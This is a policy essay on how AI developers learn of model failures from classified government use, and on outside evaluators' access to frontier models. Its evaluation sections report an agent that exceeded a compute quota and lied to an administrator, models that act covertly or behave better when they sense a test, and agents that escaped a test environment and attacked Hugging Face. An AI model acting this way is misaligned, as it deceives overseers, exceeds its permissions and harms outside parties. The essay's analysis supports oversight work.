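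In the British precedent most relevant to a developer, the Treasury barred the British financial sector in 2009 from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court struck the order down in 2013, holding that the Treasury should have let the bank respond beforehand and hadn't justified singling it out when other Iranian banks posed a similar risk. Anthropic's complaint that rival models could find the same flaws is an argument of the second type. The court had also reluctantly agreed to read a secret judgment in the case, and its president, Lord Neuberger, wrote afterwards that nothing in it could have affected the outcome.

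### The least a developer must be told

A repair and a challenge require different information. The requirements become clearer when each possible reply to a finding is taken separately.

| The developer's reply | What it has to know first |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't do this. | The version and settings, the type of method, and what the testers counted as success |
| It does, but the result is harmless. | What the model produced, and the scale the government uses to judge severity |
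| Other models do the same. | A task it can run on those models, or the government's scores for them |
| It did, but the safeguard now works. | The test that the repair has to pass |
| The order goes further than the danger requires. | The legal basis, the scope, and the harm the order is meant to prevent |

The hypothetical Heron model, which helped agency staff in 14 of 20 attempts at an attack, shows what the third reply involves. Suppose its developer runs the same attack on a rival's model and succeeds in 13 of 20 attempts. That wouldn't settle the question, because with so few attempts the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from Heron being 24 percentage points less helpful to its being 34 points more helpful. The developer would have to run many more attempts to support its argument, and it can't start until it knows what the task was. If the agency has tested other models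 itself, it should include those scores, which would often settle the question faster.

The minimum, in writing, would be:

1. the model, the version and the safeguard that failed;
2. the kind of harm, its severity and the scale used to judge it;
3. the type of method, or an unclassified example that produces the same failure;
4. the number of attempts and successes, with any results for other models;
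5. whether government staff reproduced the failure or are relying on somebody else's report;
6. the legal basis of any restriction, what would end it, and who will consider a reply.

A developer that only wants to repair the fault could manage without the legal basis for the restriction and the comparison with other models. It would still need to know what would end the restriction, because otherwise it could fix the safeguard and remain shut down.

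None of the six items identifies an informant, an interception or a target. Only the third is likely to reveal a secret, and only when the method is secret, such as an intrusion technique that an agency still uses. By Anthropic's account, the company had learned something about the method through a demonstration and conversation by the evening of 12 June, but it had no written statement of the finding and its severity. Anthropic's statement also did not mention any condition for getting the models back.

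In an emergency, officials may be right to act before explaining why. If criminals are using a bypass to attack hospitals, people could die during a week of correspondence. That justifies a short delay in giving reasons, but not withholding them for as long as the restriction lasts. The two working days that some export rules allow for written notice would be a sensible limit.

When the method has to stay secret, somebody with a clearance must examine it for the developer. A cleared employee is the best choice if the company has one who understands the safeguard. Otherwise, an adapted version of the British model could pair the lawyer with an engineer. The two can't talk freely to the company after reading the evidence, so before they read it, the developer's staff should explain how the safeguard works, what they have already tested and which mistakes outside testers usually make.

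### How much of the secrecy is justified

According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. This argument is persuasive for the benchmark questions, because publishing them would spoil the test, as with Scale AI's chemistry questions, and a set written by the NSA would also show foreign governments which intrusion skills the agency takes seriously.

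The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, though still reasonable. If developers knew that a model was covered once it solved 60 of 100 tasks, some might tune a model to solve 59. But a company that can't estimate whether its next model will be covered can't plan for a 30-day delay. The order helps by letting the company ask, and officials could also publish examples of models above and below the threshold without revealing a score. Because the order promises to share only "assessments", a company might learn that its model passed the threshold without ever learning what it was.

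The government has offered hardly any argument for keeping the procedure secret. The official who refused to release the framework conceded that it was unclassified and named no harm that publication would cause. The terms might include details that developers consider trade secrets, such as security arrangements for model weights, but officials could remove those. Secrecy also works against the order's purpose, because developers can't volunteer for a process they know nothing about. Protect Democracy adds that secrecy prevents Congress from overseeing the terms and courts from reviewing action they can't identify.

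Some critics go further and doubt that the government has the power to impose a mandatory scheme at all. In an article on the order, Just Security argued that such a scheme would need a statute and that courts would quickly stop one without it. That is probably right about the framework, but the 12 June directive seems to have rested on a separate statute, and the order expressly leaves such powers intact. So even a published, fair and strictly voluntary framework would not by itself prevent another such directive.

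### Independent cleared assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors, which would put an outside check on the classified process without opening it to the public. The candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when the government authorises cloud services after an outside assessment. NIST would separately publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

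An assessor of this kind could catch ordinary mistakes that secrecy hides, such as a badly scored test or a missing comparison with other models. But 30 days is not long for a test, a second opinion and a reply. The federation acknowledges that its proposal would take more time and resources but considers this manageable because the centres already exist.

The centres still depend on their government sponsors, although the federation counts their working relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. This dependence is the biggest problem for the Center for Communications and Computing, because it would be checking the judgment of its own sponsor, the NSA. A Department of Energy laboratory, or another centre that the NSA doesn't sponsor, would be a better choice for reviewing the NSA's work.

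Under the proposal, an assessor that confirms a finding to the NSA also improves the decision without giving the company any information it can act on. Fixing this would take little extra work. The assessor would have to write the unclassified version of each finding, covering the six items, and state whether anything it had to leave out would change the developer's answer. Commerce would have to accept the same requirement for its export directives, since the federation's plan applies only to the order's benchmarking and would not have covered the letter that Anthropic received.

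## Reporting model failures from classified use

Soldiers and intelligence analysts also find faults in AI models, usually by accident while doing their jobs. Most of these faults are not themselves secret. A model that misreads a table on a classified network will probably misread a similar table in a hospital. Normally only the developer can retrain the model, but the analyst who saw the mistake may not be allowed to show it to the developer, who can't see it independently.

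### Why the developer sees nothing

A developer that runs its own commercial service can scan conversations for problems and send every customer a correction at once. It can do neither on a classified network, as a 2026 lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of War showed. The Department has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic can't view the Department's prompts. A monitoring program records risk scores for the prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't intervene. An installed model never changes by itself, so Anthropic has to train a new one to correct a fault. Cloud companies and the Department then test the new model, and Anthropic only responds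 to their feedback.

An automatic error report can't leave a network that has no connection to the internet, so the developer depends on somebody choosing to report the failure. The prompt is often classified. The fact that a particular unit uses a model for a particular job may be classified too, in which case an analyst can't even tell the developer what she was doing when the model failed.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that few reports of model failures reach it. The company said that, apart from the arguments over usage limits, it had only ever received positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. All language models make mistakes, so users probably either didn't report them or sent reports that never reached Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because a company in court has good reason to stress how satisfied its customers were. The order does describe one failure,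 but it happened at a civilian agency. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

### Channels back to the developer

A developer can diagnose a failure fastest by having an engineer with a clearance work where the model runs. The engineer can read the transcript, rerun the prompt and vary it until the cause is clear. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the company's cleared engineers can access an installed model only if the Department grants them access, and that they work under the Department's oversight. An engineer can't take the transcript back to the office, and the colleagues who train the next model may not have clearances, so the engineer still needs an approved way to tell them what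 went wrong.

One way to report a failure is through a reviewed transfer. Someone writes up the failure, and an official who knows the subject checks that the text contains nothing classified. The file then passes through a guard, a controlled link between two networks that rejects anything outside an agreed format. Plain text is the easiest to approve because spreadsheets and images can carry hidden data. Reviewing a one-page note might take an hour, but a long transcript could wait for weeks.

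Staff can also recreate the failure with a prompt that replaces the secret material with harmless, invented material with the same structure. They should run this prompt on the classified copy of the model first. If it fails about as often as the original, it probably reproduces the same fault. The developer can then test the prompt itself, which it couldn't do with a written description.

The simplest report an agency can send a developer is a count of failures by type, such as refusals, invented sources and misread formats. The developer can use it to decide which failures to investigate, but it doesn't show how to fix them. The developer also needs the total number of tasks, because nine date errors are more alarming in 300 tasks than in 30,000. That total can be sensitive, since a sudden jump in use could reveal that a headquarters is preparing an operation. An agency can reduce that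 risk by sending quarterly failure rates instead of totals. Counts will also be too low if most users don't report failures.

### One failure, step by step

Suppose a navy runs Heron, the hypothetical model from the hospital case, on a secret network. An analyst gives it 60 sighting reports and asks where a cargo ship was at certain hours. Military messages mark the time zone with a letter. Z means Coordinated Universal Time, and C means three hours ahead of it. Heron reads some of the C times as Z. For a ship travelling at 15 knots, that puts it 45 nautical miles from its true position. The analyst notices the error only because one position is on land.

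1. She saves the transcript with the model's version and settings, and picks "misread format" from a list. She doesn't have to describe the operation.
2. The navy warns other users on the network the same day to check time zones. They all have clearances, so this warning needs little review.
3. A cleared engineer reruns the prompt, then rebuilds it with two invented reports about ferries. The error disappears. It comes back when the engineer uses 60 ferry reports, so the length of the input matters.
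4. A reviewing official notices that the ferry reports keep the original gaps between sightings, which would reveal how often patrol aircraft pass. The engineer changes the gaps and checks that the prompt still fails.
5. The official approves the file for transfer. The developer reproduces the error on its commercial model and retrains it.
6. The navy tests the new version on the original prompt, which the developer has never seen, before installing it.

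| Prompt | Copy of Heron | Runs with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 60 sighting reports | Classified network | 12 of 40 |
| 2 ferry reports | Classified network | 0 of 40 |
| 60 ferry reports | Classified network | 11 of 40 |
| 60 ferry reports, new gaps | Classified network | 13 of 40 |
| 60 ferry reports, new gaps | Commercial service | 10 of 40 |
| 60 ferry reports, new gaps | Retrained, commercial | 0 of 400 |
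| Original, 60 sighting reports | Retrained, classified network | 0 of 400 |

If the two-report version still had a 30 per cent error rate, the chance of no errors in 40 runs would be less than one in a million. Sending that version out would have wasted everyone's time, and the developer might have concluded that the navy was mistaken. The result on the commercial service also matters to other customers, such as shipping companies and airlines, which may use similar time stamps. If the commercial model had passed, the fault would more likely have been in the navy's older copy or in the software around it, and the contractor who installed it would have needed the report instead.

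This case is fairly easy because the fault lies in the format of the input. If Heron had been wrong about the range of a secret radar, the correct answer would be the secret, and a ferry timetable could not replace it in the report. The agency could then put the right facts in documents on the classified network for the model to use, or train its own copy of the model. The developer might only see the failure as one more in a quarterly count.

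### What the rules and contracts require

The public rules cover what a developer may do to a military model in much more detail than what the military should tell the developer. In June 2026, the White House told agencies in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A repair is often a material modification, so the developer will often need approval to deliver one. Requiring approval is sensible because a new version can introduce new faults.

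Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year, for example for testing or sharing threat intelligence. The memorandum also requires agencies to exchange AI data and models with each other across their protected networks. This could help them share warnings, but the requirement doesn't include developers.

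The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include recovering from technical malfunctions, but none of its instructions uses the term. It called for a classified annex and a policy on AI in national security systems with reporting requirements, both due by 3 September. The memorandum's public text doesn't require agencies to report failures to developers, though the annex or the policy could.

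*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen, a former NSA official, and Horowitz, explains that the new approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. In-house testing should teach agencies more about their models, but it also leaves more of that knowledge on classified networks. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the previous memorandum came with minimum risk-management practices for agencies, while the new one has no such framework.

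Little public information exists on what AI contracts require when a model fails in classified use. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and in May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Neither the order nor the announcement specifies who must report a failure, to whom or how soon. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects NSPM-11's policies to become contract requirements. It also notes that an order of 20 November requires federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that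 officials consider privileged. A developer that learned of a failure might therefore have trouble telling Congress.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute was mainly about who decides how the military may use a model. In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic wouldn't give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. In the lawsuits that followed, the two sides also argued about what a developer can see and change once its model is on a military network.

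The Department relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation and called Claude a black box controlled by a hostile party. Anthropic replied that it had no back door, that its staff couldn't log in to change a running model, and that it could influence Claude only before the Department deployed it. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this and set aside one designation, noting that the Department had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

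A month later a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Department can't rely on models "trapped in amber". Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the court pointed to restrictions in Claude that had more than once blocked tasks for government users. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deliberate subversion and deception, not limits a contractor had openly stated. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is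 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on remote control. The point about new versions is harder to answer, because a developer could introduce an unwanted restriction the same way it delivers a repair. Testing each version helps to detect restrictions and check repairs, but only for behaviour that the testers think to try. User reports would catch some of what testing misses. They would also help to separate faults from policy, since a refusal looks the same to the user whether or not the developer intended it.

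One episode shows why both sides might avoid such reports. In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. According to press reports in the appeal record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The California court found nothing in the record to show whether the question was about Claude's ability to do the job, the ethics of the operation or something else. Neither side disputed that Anthropic's chief executive had told the Department, before the designation, that the company had no objection.

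The Department's worry is understandable, because a supplier that asks about a secret operation might be deciding whether to allow the next one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. But a developer would have to ask much the same question to learn whether its model worked, and since March 2026 any developer has had a good reason not to ask.

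Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits if the Department called in real time to request them. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a role in approving operations. Secrecy alone would have made the arrangement Michael described a poor idea, because an officer would have had to describe a live operation to a company over the phone.

### Separating causes from blame

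The US armed forces have long dealt with a similar fear of speaking up. After a serious aircraft accident, they normally hold two investigations. A safety board looks for the cause so the service can prevent another crash. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the service may not use their protected statements to discipline anyone. A separate board gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and the public. It receives the physical evidence and flight data but not the confidential statements, so it must interview the witnesses again.

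American courts have upheld this arrangement, known as the safety privilege. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a federal appeals court protected confidential testimony about a bomber crash but allowed disclosure of the mechanics' factual findings. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that companies couldn't use the Freedom of Information Act to get confidential statements from an Air Force safety investigation.

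Separating causes from blame would also work well for AI. An analyst who trusted Heron without checking its answer has a reason to keep quiet, and she would have less of one if she were promised that nobody would use her report to punish her. The developer would need a promise too, because in the California case the government's briefs repeatedly cited the CDC refusals, a fault that Anthropic had helped to fix. Under a similar privilege, the Department couldn't use a developer's account of a fault against the developer in a contract dispute, and the developer couldn't use a failure report to enforce its usage policy. Either side could still raise a serious complaint through a separate inquiry that gathered its own evidence. That inquiry would have an advantage over a crash investigation because it could rerun the saved prompt on the same model.

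Other parts of the precedent don't transfer. A crash is obvious and sets off an investigation, but a wrong answer may go unnoticed, so an agency would also have to check samples of its logs. It couldn't convene a board for every small error and would have to reserve full investigations for failures that caused serious harm or nearly did. A promise of confidentiality might persuade the analyst to talk, but it wouldn't declassify what she said, so the developer would still need one of the four channels to learn it. The companies that lost in *Weber* had made the ejection equipment, but when a model fails, its developer is the one that most needs the information.

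The services use the privilege so routinely that there is little to compare it with, which makes it hard to measure how much it improves candour. Courts developed the privilege for aircraft accidents and might not extend it to AI without a new regulation or statute. There appears to be no public example of a developer receiving a report of a model failure from a classified network and sending back a fix, so nobody outside government can say whether fear of blame or the difficulty of moving the evidence is the bigger obstacle.

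## Giving outside evaluators access to company secrets

A developer is free to show outsiders its trade secrets but rarely wants to show them everything, and an evaluator who sees too little can't say much about whether a model is safe. The usual compromise is structured access, in which outsiders study a model or records under technical and contractual limits without receiving copies. For example, an evaluator might query an unreleased model through a connection the developer monitors and read confidential test results at the developer's office.

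In 2022, Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, a way of releasing AI models that lets people use them through an interface the developer controls instead of downloading them. Researchers soon applied the idea to safety testing. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated what access outside researchers needed. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that questioning a model is not enough for a rigorous audit.

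Developers have since given outside evaluators more access, though unevenly. In spring 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit group that tests AI agents, examine internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish.

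### What each depth of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model and treats information about the model separately. The deeper levels involve the model's internals, such as its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text, and its gradients, which measure how changes inside the model would change its output.

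| Access | What the evaluator gets | Safety questions it can answer | Secrets it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning or with safeguards removed | Can the model do something dangerous when asked? Does the safeguard stop known attacks? | What an unreleased model can do, and reasoning that a rival could train on |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | The probability of each possible next word, some activations, the safeguard filter's responses, and the ability to train the model further | How likely is a rare answer? Does extra training bring out a hidden ability? | The model's size and structure, and weaknesses in the filter |
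| Full internals ("white-box") | All activations and gradients, and direct access to the filter | Does the model recognise a test, or represent a lie, without writing it down? | Enough detail to help someone reconstruct parts of the model |
| Records | Training data, test reports, safeguard designs, incident lists | Did the developer test what it claims to have tested? Did any results conflict? | Training methods, data sources and known vulnerabilities |

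Evaluators can learn a lot by querying a model if the developer gives them the right version. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 would report a false value when this served a goal in its instructions. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 did so in 3 per cent of runs, compared with 93 per cent for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety training. An evaluator with only the finished model would have found it mostly honest, without learning how much that honesty depended on safety training.

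Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evaluators want to read the raw reasoning traces because they help distinguish deliberate deception from a mistake, but a rival that obtained enough traces could train its own model on them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends limiting how long evaluators have access and how many queries they can make, which makes large-scale copying harder. It cites Apollo's rate-limited access to the traces of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models as a precedent.

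OpenAI's system card for the two models describes an Apollo test in which an agent had 100 credits of computing time and was told not to change its quota. The agent raised the quota to 500 and later told an administrator that it had kept to the original limit. The card adds that studying internal reasoning traces might allow further assessment of such risks, so Apollo's limited access seems to have left some questions open. That access has probably grown since then. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* describes an Apollo researcher, Bronson Schoen, who spends much of his working time reading raw traces from frontier developers.

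Reading traces is not always enough, because models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and may then behave better. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which Apollo removed the passages where o3 reasoned that it might be in a test. The rate of covert actions, meaning rule-breaking that the model hid, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Inserting such reasoning instead lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A tester who could only send queries would have measured just the 13.2 per cent. Editing a model's reasoning is artificial, so 24.2 per cent isn't necessarily how often o3 would misbehave in ordinary use, but the experiment shows that the ordinary test result was not reliable either.

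A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Anthropic's staff found signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test in its activations in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent in its written reasoning. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted full access to internals on a closed-source model, so most of the evidence that such access helps comes from open models and developers' own staff. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same kinds of access as a developer's internal testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but it is reasonable because the developer has already built the tools and decided they were worth using.

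Deeper access to a model makes its secrets easier to steal. Researchers have shown that next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure, and gradients could in principle help someone recover parts of the weights. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators run approved operations through an interface. Secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor whose data the machine's operator can't read, may eventually allow deeper access.

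Some safety questions, such as whether a filter was switched on, concern things outside the model, so an evaluator needs the developer's records to answer them. Developers can share these records in varying detail. In one case OpenAI gave METR only an attestation, a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Fuller disclosure would include methods and sample sizes, or complete test reports and transcripts. An evaluator can also check a developer's written safety case. METR lists an October 2026 review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August risk report.

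### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two papers from January 2026 turn these options into scales. Charnock and colleagues define three Access Levels (AL) for what access an evaluator gets. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What it involves | State of practice in January 2026 |
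|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, versions without safeguards, basic information | Queries before release were normal, but evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week |
| AL2 | AL1 plus further training, next-word probabilities, filter responses and detailed test methods | Developers had granted parts of this on separate occasions |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full internals, complete test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Experimental |
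| AAL-1 | An assessment of a particular system that relies heavily on the company's information | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Fewer assumptions still; at AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

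Charnock and colleagues built their levels from published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They matched the levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining the term precisely. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a one-week test falls short even of AL1. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they had only public information, and that developers may give evaluators more access in private.

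They consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier developers, citing separate precedents. OpenAI, for instance, has offered further training and next-word probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have shown British and American government testers how their filters work. These precedents suggest that each part of AL2 is feasible, but granting everything at once, for 20 days, would take far more staff time than any single precedent required.

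Brundage and colleagues mostly argue from other industries, where companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and decision-making. They also want audit conclusions to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, since a developer may change its model within days. The paper's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo, which could gain influence if auditing spread, although the paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.

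A high access level doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. An evaluator with full access to a model's internals for three days may learn less than one who can only query the model but has a month. An evaluator who tests one model thoroughly may also not know whether the company's managers will read the result.

### What an access agreement has to settle

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to investigate. Their report and OpenAI's own were both published on 26 August, with lengths of 91 and 37 pages according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning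 and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' access in unusual detail, which makes it a useful case for working out what an access agreement should contain.

The agreed scope of an evaluation limits what the evaluator can conclude. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request, and OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. The agents also compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, which METR could not investigate. An agreement should list such exclusions and let the evaluator publish them, as METR did.

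Access should last long enough for evaluators to take a second look. OpenAI first planned to have the investigators on its premises for two days, but invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. These were much better evidence, because a sample chosen for signs of intrusion may make the attack look more typical of the agents than it was. Evaluators should have the right to specify how the developer draws the sample.

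Query limits affect how much outside evaluators can investigate. METR used AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI initially limited them to 40 million tokens (short chunks of text) a minute. If 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would take about 2 hours and 42 minutes. At the final limit of 400 million, it would take about 16 minutes, so the investigators could search for many more kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's cyber safeguards also interfered with the analysis until the company gave METR a version of the model without them.

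Limiting how often evaluators can query a model can make a reassuring result almost worthless. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. An evaluator with 500 runs has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing it, and would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. METR could not query the main model in the incident at all. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR could read what the agents had done, but couldn't test the same model in slightly different situations to find out why.

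Whether the evaluator works on site should depend on the material. METR's team worked at OpenAI's offices, could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems, and spoke with nine of the company's researchers in some depth. On-site work suits raw traces and internal records, which are easy to copy. Evaluators can run weeks of routine queries remotely through an account that expires, so on-site work is less well suited to those.

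The agreement should also make the evaluator disclose conflicts of interest. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. METR also disclosed that its staff knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

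METR's AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis in six days, far more than anyone could remember. A sensible rule would leave the raw material and working notes on the developer's machines, let the evaluator take away a reviewed summary, and require the developer to preserve the rest for a fixed period, such as two years. Without those records, nobody could check the findings if the two sides later disagreed about them.

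OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them to be published. METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets so readers can tell which words are the model's own. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. A stricter agreement could limit redactions to named categories, such as model architecture or personal data, and require the developer to give a reason for each one.

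An evaluator also needs the right to say what is missing. METR's report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. After an earlier evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato went further and listed the redactions: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and context about an interim report. He said that none had affected the conclusions. Such a statement is only useful if the developer can't edit it. If the developer refuses a request for a filter's error rates, the evaluator should be free to report the request and the refusal, and to write that it therefore can't say how often the filter misses an attack.

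### An illustrative four-week review

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model whose safeguard criminals bypassed, has repaired the safeguard and, before releasing a new version, wants an outside evaluator to check the repair. The schedule below is illustrative and assumes that both sides signed the agreement before day 1.

| Working days | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Reads the safeguard's design, earlier test results and the incident log in a supervised room | Opens temporary accounts, names a contact and confirms the model's version in writing |
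| 3–8 | Questions Heron remotely, with and without the safeguard, about 500 runs a day | Keeps the version fixed, or reports any change the same day |
| 9–11 | Trains a copy of Heron further through the developer's interface and studies the filter's responses | Keeps the weights on its own servers |
| 12–13 | Reads on site the reasoning traces of runs it has picked at random | Supplies complete traces and attests that it has cut nothing |
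| 14 | Presents preliminary findings | Corrects factual errors and offers any missing data |
| 15–16 | Repeats doubtful tests and follows up the new data | Answers questions |
| 17 | Delivers the full report | Passes it unredacted to a committee of its board |
| 18–19 | Drafts the public version and contests redactions that go beyond the agreed categories | Proposes redactions, with a reason for each |
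| 20 | Publishes, with its own statement of what is missing | Publishes a reply if it disagrees |

The six days of queries allow for 3,000 runs, which gives the evaluator a good chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. The evaluator reads the records first so that it can aim its tests at the weakest parts of the safeguard. The schedule includes spare days late in the review because METR needed two return visits to fill gaps in its data.

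Testing and reading take only 15 of the 20 days. A developer that wanted to give evaluators the EU code's full 20 days for testing would need a fifth week for writing and redaction. If it had only one week, it could skip the extra training and most of the records, since the evaluator would have no time to use them. The public version should then describe the work as a check for obvious failures.

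### Leaks between rivals

Developers worry that an evaluator will carry one company's secrets to another. This is reasonable because the same few organisations work for competing developers. Apollo says it has worked with all the frontier developers on pre-release tests, and METR's spring report covered four of them. An evaluator who learns about an effective training method at one company will still know it when working with the next. Charnock and colleagues consider deliberate leaks unlikely but warn that evaluators could pass on knowledge unintentionally.

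Developers can reduce the risk by showing each evaluator only what the test requires. Someone checking whether a filter blocks attacks needs the filter's error rates, but probably not the details of how the model's training data was put together. Large accounting firms audit competing companies with separate teams, and an AI evaluator could do the same for its most sensitive work. This is harder for small organisations. Three people worked on METR's investigation, and a rule barring them from working on any other developer would soon exhaust the supply of experts.

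This objection justifies keeping training methods from most evaluators, and perhaps limiting access to full internals to people who accept a long waiting period. It is a weak reason to stop evaluators from running queries or reading a few hundred traces under supervision. Developers accept a larger risk of the same kind whenever an engineer leaves for a competitor.

### The developer's veto over publication

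Critics of the Hugging Face investigation objected to OpenAI's control over the result. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact what it didn't like and refuse METR access next time. Another thought the team was far too small and the scope too narrow, and compared the exercise to a cover-up. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their access proved insufficient.

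OpenAI's power to redact the report seems to have done less damage than the limits on the investigation's scope. If OpenAI had secretly removed something important, METR's opening statement would have been false, and METR would have risked its reputation by signing it. OpenAI also didn't remove everything unflattering, since the report includes the finding that about 700 agents joined the attack. But no statement about redactions can make up for questions the investigators weren't allowed to ask.

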